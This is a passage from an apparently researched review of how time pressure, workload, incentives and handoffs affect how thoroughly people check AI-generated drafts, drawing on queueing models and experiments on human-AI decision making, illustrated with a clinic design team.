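With κ = 2, half an hour of review catches about 63% of errors. With K = 10, a draft that has a 15% risk of error gets the following treatment:

| Cost of reviewer time, θ | Threshold, π* | Review time | Risk left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 12 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | none | 15% |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally skilled, see the same 15% risk and know what an error would cost. The only difference is that the one in the bottom row has more work waiting. Parasuraman and Manzey explained lapses like this by where people direct their attention, but in this model they occur without inattention or any other cognitive bias. Warning the reviewer about automation bias would therefore not change the result.

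Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the loss from the extra waiting in the queue that a little more time per task would cause. That loss grows with 1/(1 − busy fraction)², which is 4 for a team that is busy half the time, 25 at 80% and 100 at 90%. A few more tasks can therefore greatly increase the loss from an hour of review. A deadline would have a similar effect if it made each hour of waiting more harmful, though that is again an interpretation.

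Riskier work can also reduce scrutiny. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows with the same arrival rate, one of which receives more high-risk drafts. Those drafts need more review and cause more rework, so the queue lengthens and θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32. This raises the threshold for reading a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer in the riskier workflow passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without reading it.

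The model probably exaggerates this effect for a team that repairs its own mistakes, because it keeps K fixed. Part of the loss from an escaped error is the team's own repair time, which also becomes more valuable as the queue grows. Suppose the K of 10 includes 2.33 hours of repair. K then rises to 17 when θ rises from 1 to 4, so the threshold is 12% instead of 20%, and the 15% draft still gets about seven minutes of review.

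A Friday deadline is different because the repair can wait until next week, when an hour is less valuable. K then stays near 10, and skipping the review makes sense again. By this reasoning, a short rush gives people a stronger reason to skip checks than a permanently long queue does.

The trade-off between accuracy and delay predates generative AI. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, modelled diagnostic services in which one more test improves a diagnosis but keeps other people waiting. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* describes a laboratory test of decision rules for this kind of problem, in which people showed biases. The review times in the table are therefore those a well-informed reviewer should choose, and real reviewers may cut their checking by more or less than the model recommends.

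### A simpler capacity condition

A team lead is unlikely to estimate θ on a Thursday afternoon. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a condition that needs only three numbers:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the hours needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer hours available. For the clinic team on Thursday, V × L is 7.5 hours and C is 4 hours, so the coverage ratio, C/(V × L), is 53%.

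The capacity condition is close to the queueing model's requirement that work must not arrive faster than the team can do it. A manual team that is busy 90% of the time meets this condition, but its tasks still wait almost five hours in Bartolucci and Vivo's example. The condition also can't be used to predict which outputs will go unread, whereas the threshold rule implies that the reviewer will skip the ones that look safest.

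Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and volume can outgrow review. If the review load grew by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity would postpone the shortage by only 2.6 years. A design team has more control over its intake, because the lead can tell engineers to hold a pull request until Monday, while a patent office can't turn applicants away just because it is busy.

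Some checks need little human time. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, splits checking into a mechanical share, which can grow with volume, and a remainder that needs people:

Share checked = mechanical share + (1 − mechanical share) × capacity / human load

In Gan's example, a fifth of checking is mechanical and people have time to do half of the rest, so 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% gets checked. If volume doubles, this falls to 40%. By the same formula, if tests can do four-fifths of the checking on code, doubling the volume would lower the share checked from 90% to 85%. For concept screens with no mechanical check, it would fall from 50% to 25%. The figures for code are too high, though, because the formula counts a test as a check even if the engineers wrote it to match the wrong screens.

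People who produce drafts may also respond to how often anyone checks them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models researchers who divide their effort between being right and looking right. The chance that a paper gets a real check is review capacity divided by demand, capped at one. As that chance falls, looking right brings more reward, and once it falls far enough, the researcher puts no effort into being right.

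Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers with limited time who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. As writing gets easier, readers verify a smaller share of papers. They stop reading unknown authors and trust established ones without checking.

Both models concern academic publishing, where readers often don't know the author, whereas the clinic team's lead can question the designer in person. But the lead might approve AI screens with little checking because the designer has a good record, and the designer might notice that nobody reads the error messages. The risk π would then rise because checking had fallen, an effect that Bartolucci and Vivo leave out.

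### One reviewer who knows the risk

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the reviewers as a single pool of attention. They suggest interpreting capacity as the scarcest reviewers' time, because counting everyone's hours would give the wrong answer. The clinic team's five people may work 200 hours a week between them, but the relevant capacity is the lead's four hours. AI could save the designer and engineers several hours of drafting while giving the lead more to review. Bartolucci and Vivo consider separate junior and senior reviewers one of the most important extensions to the model.

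The basic formula also assumes that tasks arrive independently, whereas design work tends to arrive in bursts before a deadline. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the variance wedge worse, but their approximation for bursty arrivals doesn't show this in their main example. If the gaps between arrivals have a squared coefficient of variation of 3 instead of 1, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour rises sharply, to 1.55 hours by hand and 1.34 hours with AI. The wait is now shorter with AI because the bursts affect it much more than the difference in how predictable the tasks are. These figures are rough, since the approximation is exact only near full load.

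A more doubtful assumption for design work is that a glance reveals the risk. A polished AI draft makes the risk easy to underestimate. Suppose the product manager thinks the interview summary has a 2% chance of a serious omission when the real chance is 15%. With θ = 1, the threshold for checking is 5%, so the manager skips the check, although the real risk warrants 33 minutes of checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses almost the same rule for checking to calculate how much time is lost by misjudging an AI's reliability. In one example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a repair takes ten minutes, and an error that escapes takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking saves time if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Suppose the AI makes errors often enough that a reviewer would check its output even if they believed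 it was ten times more reliable than it is. A reviewer with that belief finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors that escape turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. Believing the AI is ten times less reliable than it is leads to a net loss of only about seven minutes per task.

When a reviewer judges the risk correctly, 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected error, whether the AI is wrong 2% of the time or 30%. A better AI shortens the checking but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until the AI is good enough not to check. Bartolucci and Vivo's rule has the same property. At θ = 1, a draft with a 40% risk of error gets about an hour of review and ends up with a 5% risk, the same as a draft that started at 15%.

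Lijo tested the prediction about overconfidence on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result shows that overconfidence can reduce checking in this way, but not that it does so in people.

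Measuring the true risk takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, a team would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The clinic team produces one interview summary a week, so this would take almost seven years, and the team would have changed models many times by then.

### When the next team pays for the error

In the threshold rule, K is the loss that the reviewer takes into account, but in a design organisation other people often bear most of that loss. If the product manager passes on a faulty summary, the engineers rewrite the code and the support staff phone the clinics. Huang and colleagues model this by giving the worker and the institution different losses from failure.

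Suppose an escaped error costs the company 10, as before, but the reviewer bears only 3 of it. With κ = 2 and θ = 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 1/(2 × 3), or 17%. The draft with a 15% risk now gets no review, although there is no rush and the reviewer knows the risk. The chance that its error reaches the next team rises from 5% to 15%. In this example, a reviewer who bears less than a third of the cost will skip the check.

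Sending all rework to another team would improve the reviewing team's own figures. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, it cuts the human time per AI task from 0.85 to 0.5 hours. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait falls from 42 minutes to five. In a 40-hour week the team handles 20 tasks, three of which contain escaped errors that take the next team seven hours to repair. These figures assume the reviewing team still spends half an hour on every review, which it has less reason to do when another team does the rework.

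Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if an organisation measures only the team that uses it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to people downstream. Something similar happened without AI in Trist and colleagues' divided unit, where coal cutters left coal behind for the next group.

A handoff can lower K further if the reviewer expects the next team to check the work, which is one of the excuses on Hollnagel's list. In the model, this expectation is a sound reason to skip the check only if the next team does check the work.

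## Experiments on individuals under time limits and performance pressure

The reviewers in these models know how serious a mistake would be and divide their time accordingly. Researchers have tested what people do in practice by giving them a task and help from an AI, putting some of them under time pressure, and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use puzzles or questions with a few possible answers. A recent one comes closer to design work, because participants had to read conflicting sources and write up a reasoned decision.

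### Ten minutes or thirty

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city council member. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical. Some were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Each participant wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer, a task somewhat like writing a design brief from patient interviews.

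Half the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Zhi and colleagues also varied when participants could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and loaded with all seven documents. Some had it for the first third of their time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

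| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Documents recalled, 10 min | Documents recalled, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the AI from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started on their own did best when they had 30. There is strong evidence that the effect of AI access depended on the time available (p < 0.001), but the evidence for differences between individual groups is weaker. At 10 minutes, both groups that started with the AI scored significantly higher than the group that got it late, but not significantly higher than the group that never had it. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score.

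The published standard errors imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 3 points. At 10 minutes, the gap between early and late access is therefore about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and at 30 minutes, the gap between constant access and none is about a third. With the groups pooled, people who started with the AI scored about 1.3 points more than the others at 10 minutes and about 1.2 points less at 30, and each gap is roughly three times its standard error. The reversal is probably real, although a comparison chosen after seeing the results tends to look stronger than it is.

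The 10-minute result is fairly easy to explain. People with early access often used the chatbot to summarise the documents, which saved them reading time. People with late access worked alone for almost seven minutes, which left just over three minutes to use the chatbot, and 38% of them made little or no use of it.

More surprisingly, people who started with AI gained less from the 30-minute limit than people who started without it. The additional 20 minutes raised scores by only 0.7 points with early access and 1.2 with constant access, compared with 3.9 with late access and 3.0 with no access. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. With the longer limit, this number rose by about two among people who started without AI and hardly at all among those who started with it. People with constant access also opened fewer documents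 while writing, an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6 for people without AI.

The amount of AI use can't explain the difference between early and late access, because when participants had 30 minutes, the early group had the chatbot for the first ten and the late group had it for the last ten.

Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. People with constant access for 30 minutes saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies, but their essays included only 4.4. People who never had the AI included 5.1. The AI users could have included more than that by copying every valid argument they were shown, but they seem to have stopped looking for arguments too early.

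Starting with the AI also left people knowing their sources less well. At 30 minutes, people with constant access recalled about one fewer document than people without AI, a statistically significant gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer documents, 34% compared with 44%. If the same happens at work, a product manager who starts from an AI summary will be less able to notice what it left out. The manager might not be aware of this reduced ability, since people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups.

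Late access to the chatbot had a distinct benefit when people had enough time. People working without AI tended to argue one side. Those who got the chatbot for the last ten minutes wrote a similar number of arguments but balanced the two sides better. Eight of them had argued only against the offer before they got access, then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour.

### Agreement, wrong answers and quality

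Zhi and colleagues measured the quality of the finished work. Many other experiments measure how often people agree with the AI, or how often they accept its wrong answers. Reports of such experiments often call all three "reliance", although one can rise while another falls.

Suppose an AI sorts 100 patient messages into urgent and routine, and gets 80 right. Two reviewers go through the list:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
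|---|---|---|
| Right labels overruled | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Wrong labels overruled | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 25% | 75% |
| Final labels that are right | 95% | 75% |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, separately records adherence (agreement with the advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice) and whether the final decision matches that of experts. A study that recorded only agreement would not distinguish following correct advice from following wrong advice.

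In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the weight that participants gave to the AI's suggestions rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This suggests that people doing such a task move further towards an AI's answer when they are in a hurry. But the figure averages over good and bad suggestions, so part of the rise could be sensible use of good advice. The comparison also included only 28 people.

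### Logic puzzles with a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured accuracy, speed and acceptance of flawed answers in the same people. In each puzzle, participants treated a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short reason each time. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle (AI-first order). Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer (human-first order).

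In one of their two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one counting down the whole session and one counting down 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red, but participants could carry on, so the pressure came from seeing the timers.

| | Flawed AI answers accepted | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
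| AI-first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| AI-first, timer | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Human-first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Human-first, timer | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| No AI, no timer | – | 86 | 66% |
| No AI, timer | – | 44 | 51% |

A second-best medicine earned half a point towards accuracy, but Swaroop and colleagues counted it as flawed when they measured overreliance.

In AI-first order, the timers significantly increased the acceptance of flawed answers. The increase in human-first order was smaller and could be due to chance. With timers, people in AI-first order accepted significantly more flawed answers than people in human-first order, while without timers the two groups were similar. The increase was 10 percentage points larger in AI-first order, but the standard errors suggest a margin of error of about 17 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that answering first protects people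 from time pressure.

Accuracy fell by only three points in either order, partly because 60% of the recommendations were the best available, so following the AI was usually the right choice. People also got through far more puzzles. At these speeds, someone in AI-first order would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. Their score would rise from about 12 to 22, but they would also accept about seven flawed answers instead of three. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each flawed answer. There were none in these puzzles, because the aliens were imaginary, but four more faults in a booking app could easily take longer to repair than the time saved by hurrying.

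The AI was most useful when people were rushed. With timers, people in AI-first order were right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for people with no AI. This fits Zhi and colleagues' finding that early access helped at 10 minutes. People in human-first order did badly at 10 minutes in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, but in the puzzle experiment they did as well as people in AI-first order. A likely reason is that everyone in the puzzle experiment had time to use the AI's answer, a single recommendation with a one-line reason.

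In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the AI's answer first, they accepted flawed answers 51% of the time without timers and 56% of the time with them, which was not a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked with timers kept much the same habits once the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

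Practice might explain this too, since people get faster as they learn a puzzle. But people in AI-first order took an average of 48 seconds in the blocks without timers, compared with 76 seconds for people in the larger experiment who never saw timers. Both groups spent 20 minutes on the puzzles, so they had similar time to practise. The groups were made up of different people, but the gap suggests that the timers had a lasting effect.

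Hollnagel's trade-off allows for people to resume a skipped check once they have time, whereas in Vaughan's account they go on skipping it. The participants got no feedback on their answers after the practice puzzles, so nothing appeared to go wrong, and they kept the shortcut. That fits Vaughan's account better, although the experiment covered minutes of work by individuals rather than years in an organisation.

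People also differed a lot in how many flawed answers they accepted, and those who accepted many in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right 55% of the time when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who accepted fewer flawed answers did about equally well in either order, and finished sooner when the AI went first. Requiring everyone on the clinic team to answer first might therefore slow down some people who don't need to.

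### Which answer comes first

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one encounters and adjust too little. Adjusting takes time and effort, so a time limit should leave people closer to that first answer.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class. After some training, participants saw each student's details together with an AI's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In 8 of the 36 cases, Rastogi and colleagues had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to notice. People accepted the reversed prediction 52% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25.

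In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI was wrong in seven of these cases too, judging by the accuracy figures Rastogi and colleagues report. More time therefore helped people find errors they knew enough to recognise, but otherwise made little difference. An extra hour will help the clinic team's lead catch a misleading error message, but it may not help them notice a missing family account if they have never read the interviews.

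Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) report what looks like the opposite result in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's and then making a final decision. The experiments varied the time allowed for the first answer and the final decision separately. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision.

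Anchoring can account for both results. Rastogi and colleagues' participants started from the AI's answer, so more time let them move away from it. Cao and colleagues' participants started from their own answer and tended to keep it, so more time let them move towards the AI's. More agreement does not necessarily mean more overreliance, because someone who has time to consider a suggestion may find that it is better than their own answer and be right to change their mind.

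In Swaroop and colleagues' human-first results, the acceptance of flawed recommendations rose slightly with the timers, from 36% to 44%, though it should have fallen if people in a hurry simply kept their first answer. The rise may be due to chance. The timers also allowed only 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for reconsidering it, and people may not have believed in a rushed first answer strongly enough to keep it. Cao and colleagues found that the effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task, so there may be no general rule for that stage.

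In a design team, the same deadline could therefore cause different mistakes depending on the order of work. A designer who starts from AI concepts has too little time to move away from them. A lead who has already decided that a pull request is fine may dismiss a warning from an AI code reviewer late in the day, even if the warning is right. A team that measured only how often people agreed with the AI would see agreement rise in the first case and fall in the second.

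Impatience can also cause underreliance when there is no deadline. *To Use or Not to Use* reports an experiment with 508 online participants that varied how long an AI tool took to produce its output and compared people's choices with the best strategy. People gave up on a useful AI too early in some conditions and waited longer than its help was worth in others. They made similar mistakes when the experiment varied the AI's error rate.

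### Stakes and the clock

Performance pressure and time pressure often come together at work, but Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied them separately. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then confirmed or changed the answer, under three payment schemes in random order:

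- **Baseline:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Higher stakes:** 50 cents for each correct answer, and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one.
- **Time limit:** 50 cents for each correct answer given within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money led people to spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit cut their average time per review to 20 seconds, from about 30 in the baseline, and their accuracy fell slightly. Most could have worked at their normal pace and still earned the bonus.

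Haduong and Smith also measured how often participants with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and how often those with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. For participants who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, both rates fell significantly under the time limit. Haduong and Smith attribute this to people relying more on the AI. But people who followed the AI more often would also switch to its right answers more often, so the first rate should have risen. It seems more likely that people in a hurry got worse at telling good advice from bad. One participant did report just going along with the AI on the timed reviews, so some people may have relied on it more.

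Higher stakes didn't help people who saw a ChatGPT explanation either, and made them significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. These explanations had improved the use of advice in the baseline, but both kinds of pressure cancelled that benefit. The explanations were also weak evidence, because Haduong and Smith told ChatGPT which verdict to justify, and it could have justified the opposite verdict just as readily. Another group saw the review with the words that had influenced the AI's verdict highlighted. Higher stakes made this group more likely to accept correct advice, but no more likely to accept wrong advice.

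The accuracy results need some caution. The text reports that ChatGPT explanations raised accuracy significantly, but an appendix table gives identical accuracies for all three explanation groups.

The task may explain why greater care made so little difference. People can identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Even careful participants therefore had little basis for their judgements. Stakes had more effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where having money at stake increased correct answers among people who had AI advice but made no meaningful difference among people without it. People also requested advice much less often when money was at stake. Higher stakes may therefore lead people to examine advice more critically, but this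 only helps if they can find the faults.

On this evidence, higher stakes tend to make people more careful, sometimes with better results, while a time limit makes them hurry and often makes them worse at using the AI. Haduong and Smith never combined the threat of a loss with a time limit, but the clinic team could face both on Friday. Higher stakes might make the lead want to check for longer than time allows. They could also add to the hurry, since some of Haduong and Smith's participants rushed even though they had time to spare.

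### From paid strangers to designers

Most of these participants were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them and assign them to conditions at random, so if people with a timer accept more flawed answers than people without one, the timer is the likely cause. In a design office, teams with tight deadlines may also have junior staff or difficult clients, so it is hard to tell which of these affected their checking.

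The main weakness is that the participants had little reason to care about errors. A participant who accepted the wrong medicine for an alien slightly reduced their chance of a $3 bonus, but never heard about the mistake or had to fix it. A designer who misses an error may have to redo the screens and explain the mistake to colleagues, and so may check more carefully. But a designer who is used to handing screens to an engineer may expect someone else to find the mistake.

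Designers also know more about their work than these participants knew about their tasks. Rastogi and colleagues' results suggest that extra time is most useful to people who can recognise an error, so it might help experienced designers more. It might help them less if experience makes them confident enough to skip the check. Swaroop and colleagues note earlier work in which experts behaved much like online participants, but they don't know whether this holds under time pressure.

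Most of the tasks had a correct answer that took less than two minutes to reach, whereas a designer can put concept screens aside and look again the next morning. Zhi and colleagues used essays, which are a better match for concept review, but they scored them against a fixed list of valid arguments, which a reviewer of concepts doesn't have.

The AI systems were also much weaker than those now in use. Rastogi and colleagues used a simple statistical model, Swaroop and colleagues decided in advance how often the AI would be wrong, and Haduong and Smith used a basic text classifier. Their participants saw flawed advice 40% to 50% of the time. If a current model is wrong far less often, accepting its answer in a hurry is less risky, but people get less practice at finding its errors. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, a current model would probably increase the advantage of starting with AI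 when time is short. It might not remove the disadvantage at 30 minutes, because GPT-4o's replies already contained more valid arguments than participants used.

*Offloading Score* (2026) uses a task much closer to a software team's work. Participants build working web applications with any AI tools they like, in either one hour or four, with 20 people in each group. But the study is designed to test a new measure of reliance. It treats the effect of time pressure as already established and predicts that a valid measure will give higher scores in the one-hour group. Higher scores would support the measure only if the effect is real, so they can't be independent proof of the effect. Zhi plans to study people doing high-stakes work, such as recruiters making hiring decisions, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department.

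Few of these experiments observed checking directly. They mostly recorded final answers and the time people took, and a slow answer could mean careful checking or just hesitation. Zhi and colleagues came closest to observing checking by recording which documents people opened while writing. The clinic team could collect similar data by logging whether anyone opened the interview transcripts before the brief went to the designer.

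## Experiments with design and product development teams

The people in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment and Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment worked alone. A team has more people who could notice a mistake, but each of them may rely on someone else to notice it. Researchers have run experiments with whole teams, first on engineering problems and later on new products. Most of these measured how good the finished design was, so they offer only indirect evidence about checking.

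### Engineering teams before generative AI

*A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which teams designed trusses, the frames of triangles that hold up many bridges and roofs, some with help from a deep-learning AI. The researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved the work of weak teams until the change, but made the work of strong teams worse both before and after it.

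One possible reason is that the AI's suggestions were better than a weak team's ideas and worse than a strong team's. If 70% of the AI's suggestions are good, following them helps a team whose own ideas are good half the time and hurts a team whose ideas are good 85% of the time. Changing the problem could have removed the weak teams' advantage if the suggestions suited the old problem better than the new one.

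*Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, from the Carnegie Mellon University lab behind the experiment, instead attributes the strong teams' losses to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, which gave the teams an "illusion of success". In this account, even rejecting bad suggestions could hurt a strong team's performance, because the team had to stop and consider each one.

Which explanation is right matters because AI has improved so much since 2021. If strong teams did worse with AI because their own ideas were better than its suggestions, a current model would leave fewer teams worse off. If they did worse because they had too much to consider, better suggestions would help less, and a model that produces forty concepts instead of four could make things worse. Teams' final scores don't show which explanation is right, since overreliance and distraction both lower them.

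Another Carnegie Mellon University paper, *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, examines how bad advice affects individual designers. People designed a truss one move at a time while an AI suggested moves. They lost confidence in the AI when it did badly but didn't gain confidence when it did well. When its accuracy changed without notice, they became less confident in themselves, even if the AI had improved. In a second study that used chess positions, bad AI advice lowered people's self-confidence, which drove their decisions to accept or reject the next suggestion.

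The university describes the result as a vicious cycle:

1. A person follows a bad suggestion, and the result is poor.
2. The person partly blames their own ability.
3. With less confidence in themselves, they become more willing to follow the AI.
4. They follow more bad suggestions.

This could happen to a junior designer on the clinic team. If patients struggle with a screen that began as an AI concept, the designer may blame their own judgement and defer to the AI more next time. A colleague could point out that the AI's concept was bad, but these studies tested people working alone, so they can't show whether that would help. Feedback alone wasn't enough in the studies, because the designers tended to draw the wrong lessons from it. So if the clinic team posts a count of omissions on the wall, as Rasmussen's approach would suggest, the count should show which ones came from the AI.

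### When the AI takes a seat on the team

The truss AI advised a team of people, but in a later experiment AI systems replaced some of the team members. In *Adaptation Through Communication*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024) had teams design a fleet of delivery drones on a shared online platform, and changed the design constraints without warning halfway through. Some teams had five people, and others had three people and two AI teammates, according to an article republished by the engineering site Wevolver.

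After the change, the mixed teams performed about as well as the human teams, but they had more trouble with coordination and communication. Xu and colleagues take the similar performance as evidence that AI partners can adapt to unexpected events. But Christopher McComb, one of the researchers, explains in the republished article that the AI agents couldn't see the changes. The people must then have passed on the new constraints or worked around the AI's outdated proposals, so they probably did much of the adapting.

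When requirements change during a project, someone also has to check which version each AI output was based on, and a late change leaves less time to do it. Suppose a clinic tells the product manager on Wednesday that patients must not move an appointment less than 24 hours beforehand. The designer and engineers hear about it over lunch, but the coding tool is still working from Monday's brief, so its code can match that brief and still break the new rule.

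An earlier experiment, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), had more encouraging results on coordination. Teams with suitable AI assistance coordinated and communicated better, and adapted better to disruptions. They also spent more effort on handling information and explored a wider range of designs. The paper summarises this as people being able to "think more and act less".

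The AI's role may explain the difference. *Focus and Modality* (McComb, Boatwright and Cagan, 2023) distinguishes AI that is a design tool from AI that guides the human problem solvers, and AI that only reacts from AI that acts on its own initiative. An AI assistant adds help to a full team, whereas an AI teammate that replaces a person leaves fewer people who can hear about a change and ask whether the design still makes sense. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and disruptions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

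### New products at Procter & Gamble

Chatbots brought AI into earlier and vaguer stages of design, where the output is a written proposal rather than something like a truss, whose strength and weight a computer can calculate. The largest experiment on this took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported it with 776 employees, and the later journal version in *Organization Science* covers 791.

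The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants worked on real needs of their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

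| | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Average length | In the top 10% | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 381 words | 5.8% | – |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 412 words | 9.5% | About the same |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% | 16.4% less |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% | 12.7% less |

AI clearly helped people who worked alone. With it, their proposals were about as good as those of pairs without AI. The evidence that it helped pairs is weaker, because the difference between pairs with and without AI was only 0.15 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over the other two groups in the last three rows was not significant at the 5% level either.

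The experiment measured the quality of the proposals, not whether the pairs had checked the claims in them. Evaluators could give a high score to a proposal that nobody had verified, and time spent verifying claims might not improve a pair's score. Because the proposals were early ideas, the researchers also couldn't see whether unchecked faults caused problems later.

People with AI also wrote more than twice as much in less time. If proposals are this long, a manager who reads every word at the same speed needs more than twice as long to read each one. Some of the time the writer saves is therefore added to the reviewer's work, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

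The researchers also measured how much of each final proposal came from the AI, counting a sentence as the AI's if it was at least 90% similar to one the AI had produced. In a substantial share of proposals, by both individuals and pairs, more than three-quarters of the sentences were the AI's. Other participants kept none of its sentences and used it only for brainstorming or feedback.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* warns against treating the first group as overreliant. Someone who questions the AI for an hour, has it rewrite the proposal five times and then keeps every sentence would get the same retention score as someone who pasted in its first answer.

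Choosing among the five ideas is closer to checking, since people had to judge which one was best. Pairs without AI picked their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI and 20% for picking at random. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on this 13-point gap is roughly 11 points. The study's advance plan focused on other questions, so the result needs repeating.

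*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that people using AI may be worse at picking their best idea because a chatbot tends to agree with them, while a colleague is more likely to object. People may also understand an idea less deeply if an AI helped develop it, which makes it harder to judge. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Likewise, the clinic team's designer might get a better screen by starting from AI concepts, but be less likely to notice which of the four is best.

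Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the poorer choices. AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to be in the top 10%. But they didn't know that other groups were working without AI, and may have assumed that everyone had the same help. In that case, their lower expectations are weak evidence of how much they doubted the AI's output.

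Research staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely developed new products also did much better with AI. This is useful, but it means that a commercial manager can submit a technical proposal that they aren't qualified to check. A reviewer can no longer assume that someone who writes competently about packaging materials knows about them. A pair with both kinds of expertise can check every part of a proposal, provided that the person with the relevant expertise reads each part.

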